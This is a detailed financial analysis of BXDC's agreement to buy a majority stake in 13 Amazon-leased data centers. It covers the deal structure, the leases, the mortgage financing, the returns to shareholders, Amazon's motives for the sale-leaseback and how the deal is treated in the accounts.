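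The fee depends on the total value of BXDC's shares, so Blackstone can earn more if the share price rises or if BXDC sells more shares. The Manager advises BXDC on when to raise money, so it has some influence over share sales.

If BXDC sold 50 million new shares at $16, its market value would rise by $800 million and Blackstone's annual fee would rise from about $16 million to $24 million. If the share price then fell to $15, Blackstone would still earn about 40% more than before the sale, while existing shareholders would have lost 6%. Because the shares trade below BXDC's cash per share, a buyback would increase the cash per remaining share but reduce Blackstone's fee.

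Blackstone's shares give it a reason not to push for a sale like this, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Selling 50 million shares at $16 would have lowered the cash behind each share from $19.28 to about $18.19. Blackstone and its employees, with about 11 million shares, would lose roughly $12 million once, while Blackstone would gain $8 million a year in fees. Before the cost of the extra work, the fees would make up for the loss in 18 months. Other shareholders would lose the same amount per share but receive no fees, so they would recover the loss only if the new money earned enough.

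## What exactly did BXDC agree to buy from Amazon?

Under the contribution agreement that BXDC signed on 11 November, Amazon will transfer the buildings to two joint ventures rather than sell them directly to BXDC. Amazon will take a large cash payment from the ventures and keep a minority interest in each. BXDC will own the rest, and Amazon will continue to use every building as a tenant.

### The exchange at closing

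Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust summarized the agreement in its 8-K and attached the full contract. Each campus has its own joint venture, so the companies on both sides come in pairs, one for each campus. The letters IN and MS in their names appear to stand for Indiana and Mississippi.

| Company | Side | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Jade IN Member LLC, Jade MS Member LLC | BXDC | Put in cash and take 75.1% of each joint venture |
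| Jade SMIN LLC, Jade SMMS LLC | Amazon | Hold the other 24.9% and receive cash |
| Amazon Data Services, Inc. | Amazon | Contributes the buildings and rents them back |
| Amazon.com, Inc. | Amazon | Guarantees the rent |

The exchange takes place at the closing, when the property and the money change hands:

1. Amazon Data Services contributes the two campuses to the joint ventures.
2. BXDC's subsidiaries put in about $1.9 billion in cash.
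3. Subsidiaries of the joint ventures borrow about $2.5 billion against the buildings.
4. The joint ventures pay Amazon in cash, and Amazon keeps an interest worth about $0.6 billion.
5. Amazon Data Services leases all 13 buildings.

The payment to Amazon comes from BXDC's cash and the loans, so it could approach $4.4 billion before costs. The contract requires a minimum payment for the purchase to close, so BXDC might have to find more money if the loans are smaller than planned.

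For Amazon, the deal is similar to selling three quarters of the property. But Amazon remains a part owner, so it will share in the joint ventures' profits and any change in the buildings' value.

### What the $5 billion measures

The whole portfolio is valued at $5 billion. *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion* (Rojas, 2026) presented that figure as the price of the 75% stake. According to secwatch.observer, the figure also includes transaction costs, so the buildings alone are worth slightly less.

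BXDC will pay much less than 75.1% of the portfolio's value because the portfolio will carry debt. The portfolio is worth about $5 billion and will have about $2.5 billion of debt, which leaves about $2.5 billion of equity. BXDC will pay about $1.88 billion for 75.1% of that equity.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the whole portfolio | $5.0 billion |
| 75.1% of that value | $3.76 billion |
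| Cash that BXDC puts in for its stake | $1.9 billion |
| Value of the interest that Amazon keeps | $0.6 billion |

Economía Digital's *Blackstone compra el 75% de dos centros de datos de Amazon* (2026) put the price at 3,200 million in its headline. If that figure is in euros, it matches the $3.76 billion at an exchange rate of about $1.17 per euro. The figure reasonably measures the value of the property behind BXDC's stake, but BXDC will pay only half of it, because the loans cover the rest.

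### The two campuses

Nine of the 13 buildings are on one campus in northern Indiana, and the other four are on a campus in Mississippi. The average building is worth $385 million and has about 50 megawatts of capacity. The 8-K doesn't break down the value or capacity by state.

Rojas reported that BXDC was looking for data centers worth between $250 million and $1.5 billion. The average Amazon building falls within that range, but the whole portfolio is worth more than three times the upper limit. By buying into all 13 data centers at once, BXDC will invest its money faster but depend on one tenant in two places.

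The portfolio's 647 megawatts cover only the computers. At full load, the campuses will need more than that from the grid because cooling and lighting also use electricity. A data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. AWS's *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a design PUE of 1.08 for the company's Georgia region. At that ratio, the 13 buildings would draw about 700 megawatts.

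BXDC didn't name either campus in its announcement. In the 8-K, it placed the Indiana buildings in "the greater Chicago data center market" and gave only the state for the others. It didn't say what Amazon runs in the buildings or mention any AI company that uses them.

At least one Amazon site in northern Indiana, a $7 billion campus in Wheatfield, Jasper County, can't be part of the purchase. BXDC signed a contract for finished buildings on 11 November, and Amazon broke ground in Wheatfield the next day. The county's commissioners had approved development agreements for the 304-acre site only in June, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Amazon breaks ground on $7B Wheatfield data center campus* (2026).

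Amazon also has a site in St. Joseph County, which includes the city of South Bend. AWS lists it as part of Project Rainier, a large group of AI computers spread over several sites. The county is in northern Indiana, but AWS doesn't link the site to the BXDC purchase, and BXDC doesn't mention the county in the 8-K. Location alone is a poor basis for a match because Amazon's data center program in the region is so large, at $33 billion according to Rojas.

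BXDC describes northern Indiana as the fastest-growing part of the greater Chicago market, secwatch.observer reported. Much of that growth may come from Amazon's own construction. If so, the growth is weak evidence that other companies would want these buildings.

### Power, water and neighbors

Amazon has published a lot about its effects on Indiana, but it writes about the state as a whole or other named sites. It also has an interest in how residents and officials see its data centers.

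The main promise on electricity is an agreement with Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO), a local utility. When a utility builds power plants and lines for a data center, it may spread the cost over all its customers and raise their bills. AWS says Amazon will instead pay for any new plants, lines and equipment it needs, as well as fees for using existing lines. The agreement provides for up to 3 gigawatts of new generating capacity, compared with the 2.4 gigawatts Amazon needs. AWS estimates that the agreement will save NIPSCO's existing customers $1 billion over 15 years.

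That saving is a forecast, and it depends on what NIPSCO's customers would have paid otherwise. More than one utility serves northern Indiana, so the agreement may not cover any of BXDC's nine buildings.

AWS reports that it withdrew 91.7 million liters (about 24 million gallons) of water in Indiana in 2025. The data centers in St. Joseph County will rely mainly on outside air for cooling. AWS expects them to use no cooling water from October to March, and only a few hours of water cooling on an average day during the rest of the year.

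Amazon is also paying for two water projects near the Kankakee River in northwest Indiana. One uses AI to help farmers irrigate more efficiently, and the other is an artificial wetland that removes excess nutrients from farm runoff. Together they should "conserve or improve the quality" of at least 100 million gallons a year. This is more than four times what AWS withdrew in 2025, but cleaning a gallon of runoff doesn't put a gallon back into the ground, and AWS may withdraw more as it opens new buildings.

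When BXDC announced the purchase, AWS vice president Prasad Kalyanaraman said the partnership would let Amazon keep expanding while "keeping communities at the center of how we build", Dina reported. AWS gives several examples of this work in Indiana:

- It supported a playground project in South Bend that it expects to benefit about 1,500 children.
- It runs two-day courses in fiber optic work at community colleges.
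- It launched a paid pre-apprenticeship in April 2025 at Ivy Tech, the state's community college system. Those who complete it are guaranteed an interview with AWS or one of its contractors.

AWS also says Amazon has more than 27,000 employees in the state, but that figure covers the whole company, including its warehouses, not just the data centers.

Without the campuses' names, readers can't match local tax breaks or residents' objections to them either. AWS does face opposition in general. ServerNews' *AWS продаст Blackstone два кампуса ЦОД и тут же арендует их* (2026), a Russian report on the purchase, links to an earlier story about AWS spending $1 billion to win over opponents of data centers.

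Amazon pays the property taxes under the triple-net leases, so any tax break would mainly affect Amazon, which would also face the higher bill when the break ended. BXDC would be affected later, if the higher bill made Amazon less willing to renew its leases.

### The leases

Amazon Data Services will rent all the space on both campuses under triple-net leases. The initial terms average 12 years, and rent rises 2.75% a year.

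The 12-year lease term is a weighted average, so some leases may end earlier and others later. Amazon has two 10-year renewal options, which could extend the average to 32 years. The joint ventures must let Amazon renew if it meets the lease's conditions, but they can't require it to renew, so Amazon has not committed to the full 32 years.

If every lease ran for exactly 12 years from a closing in December 2026, the dates would be as follows:

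| Period | Is Amazon committed to pay rent? |
|---|---|
| December 2026 to December 2038 | Yes |
| December 2038 to December 2048 | Only if it uses the first renewal |
| December 2048 to December 2058 | Only if it uses both renewals |

First-year rent should be close to the portfolio's $350 million of net operating income. With an increase of 2.75% a year, rent in the twelfth year would be about $472 million:

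$350 million × 1.0275¹¹ ≈ $472 million

Over the 12 years, Amazon would pay about $4.9 billion, almost as much as the portfolio is worth today. That total is for both owners, before interest and other costs. It excludes rent from any renewals, when the buildings will be older and Amazon will be free to leave.

Amazon.com, Inc., the parent company, guarantees the payments. Rojas names AWS as the guarantor, but the 8-K clearly identifies the parent. The guarantee lets the joint ventures claim unpaid rent from the parent, which owns Amazon's retail and cloud businesses. Otherwise, they could normally claim it only from Amazon Data Services, because that subsidiary is a separate company. S&P, a credit rating agency, rates the parent AA, its third-highest grade.

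The guarantee makes it very likely that Amazon will pay the rent it owes during the initial term. It doesn't commit Amazon to renew, and it doesn't protect BXDC if the buildings lose value.

The 8-K describes the leases as materially consistent with the standard form BXDC published before its IPO. Investors could read the general terms in May, but not the rent or length of these leases.

### Who decides what

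BXDC's subsidiaries will be the managing members of the two joint ventures. BXDC relies on the Manager, so in practice Blackstone's staff will do the work. They will collect the rent, deal with the lenders, pay out cash to the owners and make sure that Amazon keeps to the leases. Amazon will run the data centers, operating its computers and looking after the buildings.

Amazon must approve certain "major decisions and fundamental decisions". The 8-K doesn't list them, but in property joint ventures they usually include selling a building, taking on new debt and filing for bankruptcy. This limits BXDC's control. It might need Amazon's consent to sell the Indiana campus, for example.

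The joint venture agreements also restrict how the owners can transfer their interests, which gives each owner some say over who its partner is. Amazon might not want a rival cloud company as its landlord, and BXDC might not want an unfamiliar owner to take over Amazon's 24.9%. The restrictions can also make a stake harder to sell or reduce its price. BXDC may need months to sell its interest in the buildings, even though its own shareholders can sell their shares on any trading day.

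Amazon's interests as part owner and as tenant could conflict. As part owner, it benefits when the joint ventures collect more rent, but as tenant it pays all of that rent and gets back only about a quarter of what is left after interest and costs. In a dispute over repairs, it would usually gain more by winning as the tenant. The details of its approval rights therefore matter more than they would if the tenant were another company. If those rights covered legal action over the leases, Amazon could block a claim against itself.

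### The deadline and the termination fee

The closing depends on several conditions, including the minimum payment to Amazon. Lenders have committed in writing to provide both loans, but their commitments have conditions too. BXDC warned in the 8-K that the purchase might close on different terms or not at all.

Either side may end the contract if the deal hasn't closed by 31 December 2026. The contract allows the two sides to extend that date, and it doesn't lapse automatically if they miss the deadline, so they could still close in January.

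There is also a termination fee of $150 million, but missing the deadline doesn't trigger it. ServerNews blurred this point by describing the fee as compensation after a termination at the deadline. The fee applies when one side fails to close although the contract requires it to, and the other side ends the contract for that reason. In broad terms, there are three possibilities:

- If a condition remains unmet at the deadline and neither side is at fault, either can leave and no fee is due.
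- If Amazon refuses to close when it should, BXDC can end the contract and collect $150 million.
- If BXDC fails to close when it should, it can owe Amazon $150 million.

The fee is the "sole and exclusive remedy" for a side that ends the contract on these grounds, so it can't also sue for the profits it expected to make. Each side therefore knows the most it would owe if it backed out and the other ended the contract.

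The $150 million fee would matter far more to BXDC than to Amazon. It would cost BXDC about $1.49 a share, or roughly 9% of its market value in mid-November. For Amazon, it would be less than 0.1% of the roughly $220 billion the company expects to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The fee gives BXDC a strong reason to close but would hardly deter Amazon from backing out. Amazon's stronger reasons to go ahead are the cash it would receive and its reputation with other investors who might buy its buildings.

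On 25 November, Rojas still expected the purchase to close by the end of the year. As of early December, BXDC had not announced its completion, so the purchase should be treated as agreed but not closed. The announcement will probably come in another 8-K, which a listed company must file within four business days of completing an acquisition of this size.

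## Where does the $5 billion come from, and what is left for shareholders?

BXDC expects to spend nearly all of its IPO cash at closing, but that covers less than two fifths of the portfolio's value. Lenders will provide half, and Amazon will leave the rest in the joint ventures. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust gave these amounts in its 8-K:

| Source | Amount | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|
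| BXDC's IPO cash | $1.9 billion | 75.1% of the joint ventures |
| Property value that Amazon leaves in | $0.6 billion | 24.9% of the joint ventures |
| New mortgages on the buildings | $2.5 billion | Interest and repayment |
| Total | $5.0 billion | |

The figures are consistent after rounding. The mortgages leave $2.5 billion of equity, of which BXDC's 75.1% is $1.88 billion and Amazon's 24.9% is $0.62 billion.

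Amazon's $0.6 billion is property rather than cash, so about $4.4 billion is left to pay Amazon and cover the transaction costs. If those costs were 1% of the total, Amazon would receive about $4.35 billion.

Amazon sells a 75.1% stake but receives cash worth about 88% of the portfolio's value. It receives the extra cash because the joint ventures mortgage all 13 buildings, including the share Amazon keeps, and pass the borrowed money to Amazon. About $3.76 billion of the cash pays for the stake Amazon sells. The other $0.62 billion is, in effect, money Amazon borrows against the stake it keeps.

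The money from the first stage of BXDC's IPO and the planned mortgages together cover its purchase. *数据中心出表、永久资本入场 黑石与亚马逊50亿美元售后回租局* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, overlooks the mortgages. It compares an equity contribution of almost $3.75 billion with the $1.75 billion from the IPO's first stage, and warns that BXDC would have to fill a gap of nearly $2 billion with debt or new shares.

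### The mortgages

Subsidiaries of the joint ventures, not BXDC itself, will take out the loans. The loans are non-recourse, so if the borrowers stop paying, the lenders can take the buildings but generally can't claim BXDC's other assets.

Suppose Amazon moved out in 2038 and the buildings were then worth only $2.2 billion, with the full $2.5 billion still owed. The owners could hand the buildings to the lenders instead of repaying the debt. The lenders would lose $0.3 billion and couldn't make BXDC cover the loss.

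BXDC would still lose its entire $1.9 billion investment. That is nearly everything it has, so the non-recourse terms protect very little at first. They will matter more if BXDC buys other buildings, because a failure in Indiana or Mississippi wouldn't give these lenders a claim on those buildings.

Lenders usually make exceptions to non-recourse terms for misconduct. An owner that commits fraud, diverts rent or puts the borrower into bankruptcy to obstruct the lender may have to use its other assets to cover the lender's losses. Mortgages on single-tenant buildings also often let the lender hold back rent after a warning sign such as a sharp fall in the tenant's credit rating or a failure to renew the lease. BXDC could then temporarily lose its income from buildings it still owned.

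BXDC didn't name the lenders in the 8-K or give the interest rate, term or repayment schedule. Dina lists six financial advisers on the purchase: Morgan Stanley, CBRE Capital Markets, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo. Banks often lend for purchases they advise on, so some of the six may be among the lenders.

On 2 December, 金融界's *传黑石拟发7.2亿美元CMBS 为收购亚马逊(AMZN.US)承租数据中心融资* (2026) reported that BXDC planned to raise about $720 million for the purchase through commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). In a CMBS deal, a bank makes a mortgage and sells bonds to investors, who receive the borrower's payments. Morgan Stanley was arranging the sale, which was at an early stage. People familiar with the plan said the terms and timing could change.

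The $720 million in bonds is probably part of the $2.5 billion in debt. If it were additional, debt would reach 64% of the portfolio's value. Splitting the $2.5 billion equally among the buildings would put about $770 million on the Mississippi campus. That is close to $720 million, so the bonds may cover only that campus, though this is a guess from the numbers. Either way, most of the $2.5 billion would have to come from other sources.

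A weak bond sale wouldn't necessarily stop the purchase, because the lenders have already committed to the loans. But they might have to keep more of the debt themselves, and their commitments may let them charge a higher rate if investors demand one.

Blue Owl Capital, another New York investment firm, is selling similar bonds at the same time. Coen (2026), in *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal*, described financing for a newly built data center in northern Virginia that Amazon leases. Two weeks later, 金融界 reported a $400 million Blue Owl deal on an Amazon-leased facility in the same area. The two reports probably describe the same deal, although the amounts differ. The rate Blue Owl pays will be a useful guide to what BXDC can expect, but northern Virginia is a much more established market than either of BXDC's locations.

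Blackstone has borrowed against Amazon-leased buildings before. CommercialSearch's *Blackstone Lands $550M for Data Center Portfolio* reported a $550 million CMBS loan from Citigroup on 10 data centers in northern Virginia, all occupied by AWS. The portfolio was worth an estimated $1 billion, so the loan-to-value ratio was 55%. BXDC's 50% is therefore not unusual for this tenant.

But the lenders in Virginia had better security if Amazon left, because the land there was worth nearly $879 million, more than the whole loan. In Indiana and Mississippi, where land is less scarce, BXDC's lenders will probably have to rely more on Amazon's rent and on finding another tenant for the buildings.

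### The return after interest

The 7.0% cap rate gives about $350 million of net operating income in the first year. The joint ventures pay the lenders first, and the owners divide what remains. At an interest rate of 5.5%, BXDC's part would be:

75.1% × ($350 million − 5.5% × $2.5 billion) ≈ $160 million

That is 8.4% on the $1.9 billion BXDC puts in. BXDC has not disclosed the actual rate, so the rates below are assumptions. The table also assumes that both owners receive income in proportion to their stakes and that the loans require no early repayment of principal.

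| Assumed interest rate | Interest a year | BXDC's income a year | Return on $1.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | $137.5 million | $160 million | 8.4% |
| 6.0% | $150.0 million | $150 million | 7.9% |
| 6.5% | $162.5 million | $141 million | 7.4% |
| 7.0% | $175.0 million | $131 million | 6.9% |
| 7.5% | $187.5 million | $122 million | 6.4% |

At an interest rate of 7.0%, the debt costs as much as the buildings yield, so borrowing adds nothing to BXDC's return. (The table shows 6.9% only because $1.88 billion is rounded up to $1.9 billion.) Because debt and equity are equal, the return rises or falls by about one percentage point for each point the interest rate is below or above 7.0%.

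An interest rate between 5.5% and 6.5% seems plausible. BXDC earned a little under 4% on its cash in May and June, and lenders will want considerably more than that for a long loan on two campuses with one tenant.

Repaying principal would increase the owners' equity but leave less cash for dividends. If the joint ventures had to repay the loans at 5.5% interest in equal monthly payments over 30 years, they would pay about $170 million a year. BXDC would then receive about $135 million in the first year, a cash return of 7.1%. Many commercial mortgages, however, require only interest until the end of the term, when the whole loan falls due.

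Fixed-rate debt also makes BXDC's income grow faster than the rent. Rent rises 2.75%, or about $9.6 million, in the second year. Interest stays the same, so the owners keep the whole increase and their income grows by about 4.5%.

Refinancing at a higher rate could undo this. 金融界 warned that fixed rent increases may not keep pace with borrowing costs. If the joint ventures borrowed at 5.5% for five years and then had to refinance the same debt at 8%, BXDC would receive about $151 million a year, less than the $160 million it started with. This assumes the ventures' net operating income would be about $401 million by then.

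The loan term also affects how easily the joint ventures can refinance. A ten-year loan would fall due in late 2036, when the average lease would have only about two years left. A new lender would have little committed rent to count on unless Amazon had already agreed to renew. A five-year loan would fall due with about seven years of rent left, but BXDC would face the risk of higher interest rates sooner.

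### What the trust's own costs take

BXDC pays its own costs out of this income before shareholders receive anything. The largest is Blackstone's management fee, about $17 million a year at the mid-November share price. Administrative costs and credit line fees would add about $17 million a year if they continued at their May and June rate.

That would leave shareholders with roughly the following:

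| Assumed interest rate | Income after trust costs | Per share | Yield at the $20 IPO price | Yield at $16.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | $126 million | $1.25 | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| 6.5% | $107 million | $1.06 | 5.3% | 6.4% |

These figures are comparable to funds from operations (FFO). They may be slightly too low because some of the early costs were for setting up the company. According to secwatch.observer, third-quarter FFO was $0.15 a share and adjusted FFO was $0.17, so BXDC treated about two cents a share of that quarter's costs as unrepresentative of its normal business.

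Even at 6.5%, shareholders would earn more than a dollar a share each year, compared with 60 cents at the third-quarter rate. But someone who paid $20 in May expecting close to the 7% that the buildings yield would receive less, even with cheap debt.

### Half debt, against a target of 40%

The mortgages equal 50% of the portfolio's value, above the long-term target that Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust presented in August. The target allows exceptions, and because the company has made only one purchase, its overall ratio is the same as that purchase's.

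BXDC couldn't have bought the same stake with the cash it had if mortgages had covered only 40% of the $5 billion. The mortgages would have been $2.0 billion and the equity $3.0 billion. BXDC's 75.1% share of the equity would have cost about $2.25 billion, but it had about $1.94 billion. The higher debt let BXDC buy the whole stake without selling shares below their cash value or drawing on its credit line.

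At an interest rate of 5.5%, raising debt from 40% to 50% would increase the owners' expected return on equity only from 8.0% to 8.5%. It would also expose BXDC to larger percentage losses if buyers started to demand higher yields. If the market cap rate rose from 7% to 8% in the first year, the portfolio would be worth about $4.4 billion. With 50% debt, the owners' equity would fall by 25% and the loan-to-value ratio would rise to 57%. BXDC's part of the loss would be about $470 million, or $4.66 a share.

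A fall like that wouldn't make the interest hard to pay, because Amazon would owe the same rent, which would still be more than twice the interest bill at either 5.5% or 6.5%. Refinancing the loans when they fell due would be harder. A lender willing to lend only 50% of the lower value would offer about $2.2 billion, so BXDC and Amazon would have to find the other $0.3 billion or accept more expensive debt.

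BXDC has several ways to get back to 40%:

- It could wait for rent increases to raise the portfolio's value. If the cap rate stayed at 7%, this would take a little over eight years.
- It could help pay down the mortgages. The joint ventures would have to repay $0.5 billion, of which BXDC would owe about $375 million.
- It could buy more buildings with little or no debt. Counting only its share of the Amazon portfolio and its mortgages, BXDC would need another $940 million of property bought entirely with equity.

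The last two need money that BXDC doesn't have. Waiting requires none, but eight years is a long time to depend on a cap rate that BXDC can't control.

### Paying for the next purchase

After closing, BXDC will have roughly $60 million in cash left, and it may need about $20 million of that for dividends. Even if it spent the full $60 million and borrowed an equal amount, it could buy only a $120 million building, less than half the $250 million minimum in its August plan.

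BXDC can keep some of Amazon's rent each year, but not enough to buy many data centers. It will therefore have to fund further purchases with its credit line, other new debt or new shares.

The $1 billion credit line is a revolving facility, which BXDC can draw on, repay and draw on again. BXDC could use it to complete a purchase quickly before arranging a mortgage or a share sale, or to cover part of a shortfall if the Amazon mortgages turn out smaller than planned.

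The credit line is a poor source of permanent funding, though. If BXDC drew the full $1 billion and bought a data center with it, its debt would rise to about 60% of the value of its property. The line is also a corporate loan, so the banks, unlike the mortgage lenders, would normally have a claim on BXDC itself. Such agreements usually limit the borrower's total debt, which may prevent BXDC from drawing the full amount.

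If BXDC wants to keep growing without moving further from its target, it will have to sell shares. That helps existing shareholders only if the property it buys with the money raises earnings per share. Property investors call such a purchase accretive. If the new property earns too little for the number of shares issued, earnings per share fall even though the company grows.

Suppose BXDC borrows at 5.5% and receives $160 million a year from the Amazon buildings, or $1.59 a share before the trust's own costs. It then sells $500 million of new shares, borrows another $500 million at 5.5%, and buys $1 billion of property at a 7% cap rate. The new property earns $70 million and costs $27.5 million in interest, which adds $42.5 million to BXDC's income. The effect on existing shareholders depends on the price of the new shares:

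| Price of new shares | New shares | Income per share afterwards | Change from $1.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16.68 | 30.0 million | $1.55 | −2.4% |
| $20.00 | 25.0 million | $1.61 | +1.4% |
| $23.00 | 21.7 million | $1.65 | +4.1% |

Every $100 of new shares buys property that adds $8.50 to BXDC's annual income, whatever the share price. At $16.68 a share, that $100 also entitles the buyer to about $9.50 of BXDC's existing annual income, and the $1 difference comes out of existing shareholders' income. They break even at a share price of about $18.65, or somewhat higher after the banks' commissions and Blackstone's fee on the new shares.

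On the *Q2 2026 Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc Earnings Call* in August, Pell told investors that the market offered "a supportive backdrop for accretive acquisitions". He pointed out that shares in other data center REITs had risen about 30% that year. Their prices implied cap rates well below those BXDC expected on its purchases, so a REIT valued similarly could sell stock and buy buildings with higher yields than its share price implied.

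BXDC doesn't have that advantage. At $16.68 a share, its market value and its part of the mortgages imply a cap rate of about 7.5% on the Amazon buildings. Investors could therefore get a higher property yield by buying BXDC's shares than BXDC could get by buying another portfolio on Amazon's terms.

BXDC's share price rose by more than 9% at one point on the day of the announcement, 金融界 reported, which would put it at about $18.20, still slightly below the break-even price. The gap would be wider if BXDC had to buy at the low to mid-6% cap rates that Pell described as typical. At a 6.25% cap rate, with the same borrowing, BXDC would have to sell shares at about $22.65 or more to avoid reducing existing shareholders' income.

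## Why would Amazon sell buildings it has just built?

The purchase will take almost all of BXDC's cash but barely change Amazon's finances. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that Amazon still expected its capital spending to reach $220 billion this year, mostly for AI data centers. The roughly $4.4 billion it will receive from the joint ventures is 2% of that, or about a week's spending.

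### Amazon's need for cash

Amazon (2026) generated $168.3 billion in cash from its operations in the 12 months to the end of September, $37.6 billion (29%) more than a year earlier. But its net spending on property and equipment grew by $94.8 billion, so its free cash flow, which is operating cash less that spending, went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion.

AWS needs this money early. Chief executive Andy Jassy told analysts in April that AWS pays for land, power, buildings, chips and servers six months to two years before it profits from them (Gerut, 2026, *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*). The faster AWS grows, the more cash Amazon needs up front. AWS sales rose 39% in the third quarter, and Amazon projects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, so this need may not ease soon.

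Amazon can still borrow large sums, so a lack of credit doesn't explain the sale. By early July it had issued $92 billion of debt in 2026, Gerut reported, citing Bank of America. Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026) reported that Amazon planned in September to raise about £4 billion (over $5 billion). On 1 December it priced another $13 billion of bonds that investors can convert into shares. Together these come to about $110 billion in less than a year, 25 times what the BXDC deal will bring in.

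But bond investors have become less eager to buy Amazon's debt. In March, Amazon's dollar bonds drew about $126 billion of orders, according to Treasury & Risk's *Amazon issuing nearly $50 billion in bonds* (2026), and Amazon raised the size of the sale to $37 billion. In July it sold $25 billion and received orders for only about 2.5 times that amount, even after offering extra yield on the longest bonds. Bank of America wrote that "investors are pushing back," but said the resistance wasn't yet significant.

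Shareholders are also watching the spending. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on the day of its third-quarter results, and D'Innocenzio cited the cash outflow as one reason.

### A sale compared with a bond

Amazon's rent will start at 7.0% of the buildings' value and rise 2.75% a year. Selling bonds would cost Amazon less. In November 2025, it sold 40-year notes that pay 5.55%, about 0.85 percentage points more than US government bonds, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Sells $15 Billion in First U.S. Dollar Bonds in Three Years*. Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* put the gap at about 1.25 points for the 40-year note in July 2026. If government bond yields had stayed the same since November, that note would pay about 6%.

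A ten-year bond is closer in length to the 12-year leases, and it is cheaper still. In July, Amazon borrowed for ten years at 0.80 percentage points above government bonds, according to *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools*. The December convertible bonds are a poor comparison. They pay just 0.75% because buyers can swap them for Amazon shares at about $341, which was 30% above the market price when Amazon sold the bonds (Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*).

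The first-year rent of about $350 million overstates what Amazon will pay for its $4.4 billion, because it owns a quarter of the joint ventures and in effect pays that part of the rent to itself. It also bears a quarter of the mortgage interest. If the mortgages cost 5.5%, the first-year cost is:

75.1% × $350 million + 24.9% × $137.5 million ≈ $297 million

The sale would cost Amazon about $297 million in the first year, or 6.8% of the cash it receives. Interest on a $4.4 billion bond at 6% would be $264 million a year, which is $33 million less. The interest would stay the same while the rent rose, so the sale's annual cost would reach about $389 million by the twelfth year. Over the 12 years, Amazon would pay about $0.9 billion more than it would in interest on the bond.

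Amazon would have to repay the bond, whereas with the sale it has nothing to repay but gives up three quarters of the buildings. Its real cost therefore depends on what the buildings are worth when the leases end. The sale can be treated as a $5 billion loan on which Amazon pays the rent for 12 years and then hands over the 75% stake instead of repaying the money. The table shows the interest rate on such a loan.

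| Value of the buildings after 12 years | Equivalent interest rate |
|---|---|
| $6.9 billion (rises as fast as the rent) | 9.8% |
| $5.0 billion (no change) | 8.0% |
| $3.3 billion | 6.0% |
| $2.5 billion (half of today's value) | 4.9% |

Selling the buildings costs Amazon less than issuing a 6% bond only if they lose more than a third of their value. If they keep their value, Amazon pays about two percentage points a year more than it would on the bond.

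### What Amazon gets for the higher cost

AWS has said little about its reasons for selling. In the purchase announcement, Kalyanaraman mentioned expansion and communities but not financing costs, so outsiders have to infer the motives from the terms of the deal.

金融界 emphasized that Amazon can move money from buildings, which take a long time to pay for themselves, into chips and networks, which set it apart from competitors. Amazon keeps all its equipment and receives cash for the buildings. This explains why Amazon wants cash, but it could just as easily buy chips with money from a bond. Rojas wrote that deals like this shift the upfront construction cost to an outside investor, but Amazon has already built these 13 data centers and taken the construction risk. It is getting its money back, which it can use for the next site.

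A better reason to sell is that Amazon can leave later. If it owned a data center it no longer needed, it would have to sell it, find a tenant or leave it empty. As a tenant, it can move out after the first lease term, and most of any loss falls on BXDC. Part of the higher rent pays for this flexibility, which matters because the buildings have to last for decades while the equipment inside changes every few years. Future chips may need more power or cooling than these buildings can easily support, or Amazon may prefer to have its computers elsewhere.

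Amazon still carries some of the risk because it kept a 24.9% stake. If the buildings' value rose or fell by $1 billion, Amazon's share of the gain or loss would be about $249 million. The stake also reduces how much Amazon gives up by selling if the buildings turn out to be worth much more than BXDC paid.

The sale also raises money from investors who want property, namely BXDC's shareholders and the mortgage lenders. Amazon has borrowed in dollars, euros, Swiss francs, Canadian dollars and sterling this year, and each currency reaches some new lenders. If raising money through the sale instead of selling more bonds lowered the yield on Amazon's $110 billion of new debt by 0.03 percentage points, the saving would cover the sale's extra cost in the first year. But $4.4 billion is probably too little to lower Amazon's yields even that much. The benefit would be more convincing if Amazon repeated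 the sale on a larger scale, and a first deal with a buyer the size of Blackstone is a reasonable way to test that.

### What stays on Amazon's balance sheet

The headline in 金融界 describes the data centers as leaving Amazon's balance sheet. Whether they do depends on two questions under US accounting rules.

Amazon must first decide whether it controls the joint ventures. If it does, the buildings and the $2.5 billion of mortgages would appear in its accounts, because a company's accounts include the assets and debts of any business it controls, even if other investors own part of it. BXDC will own 75.1% and manage both ventures, which suggests that Amazon won't control them. Amazon's approval rights over major decisions complicate the question, but minority partners often have such rights to protect their investment.

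The transfer must then count as a sale even though Amazon stays in the buildings. It doesn't count if the leaseback is a finance lease, one that gives the tenant so much of the property's value that it resembles a purchase. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any of these tests:

- The tenant becomes the owner at the end, or has an option to buy that it is reasonably certain to use.
- The lease covers most of the property's remaining life. Companies often use 75% as the threshold.
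- The rent, in today's money, plus any value the tenant guarantees, comes to nearly all of the property's value. The usual threshold is 90%.
- The property is so specialized that the owner would have no other use for it afterward.

An option for Amazon to buy the buildings back would also, in practice, keep the deal from counting as a sale. The accounting rules allow such an option only if the price is the market value when Amazon exercises it and close substitutes are readily available. Accountants treat every piece of real estate as unique, so the buildings wouldn't meet the second condition.

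The 12-year leases should pass the two numerical tests. If the buildings last 40 years, the first term covers 30% of their life. At a 5.5% discount rate, 12 years of rent is worth about $3.5 billion today, or roughly 70% of the portfolio's value.

The lease term includes any extension that the tenant is reasonably certain to use. If it included one 10-year renewal with the same annual increases, the rent would be worth about $5.6 billion, more than the whole portfolio. Amazon would then have a finance lease, and the deal would not count as a sale.

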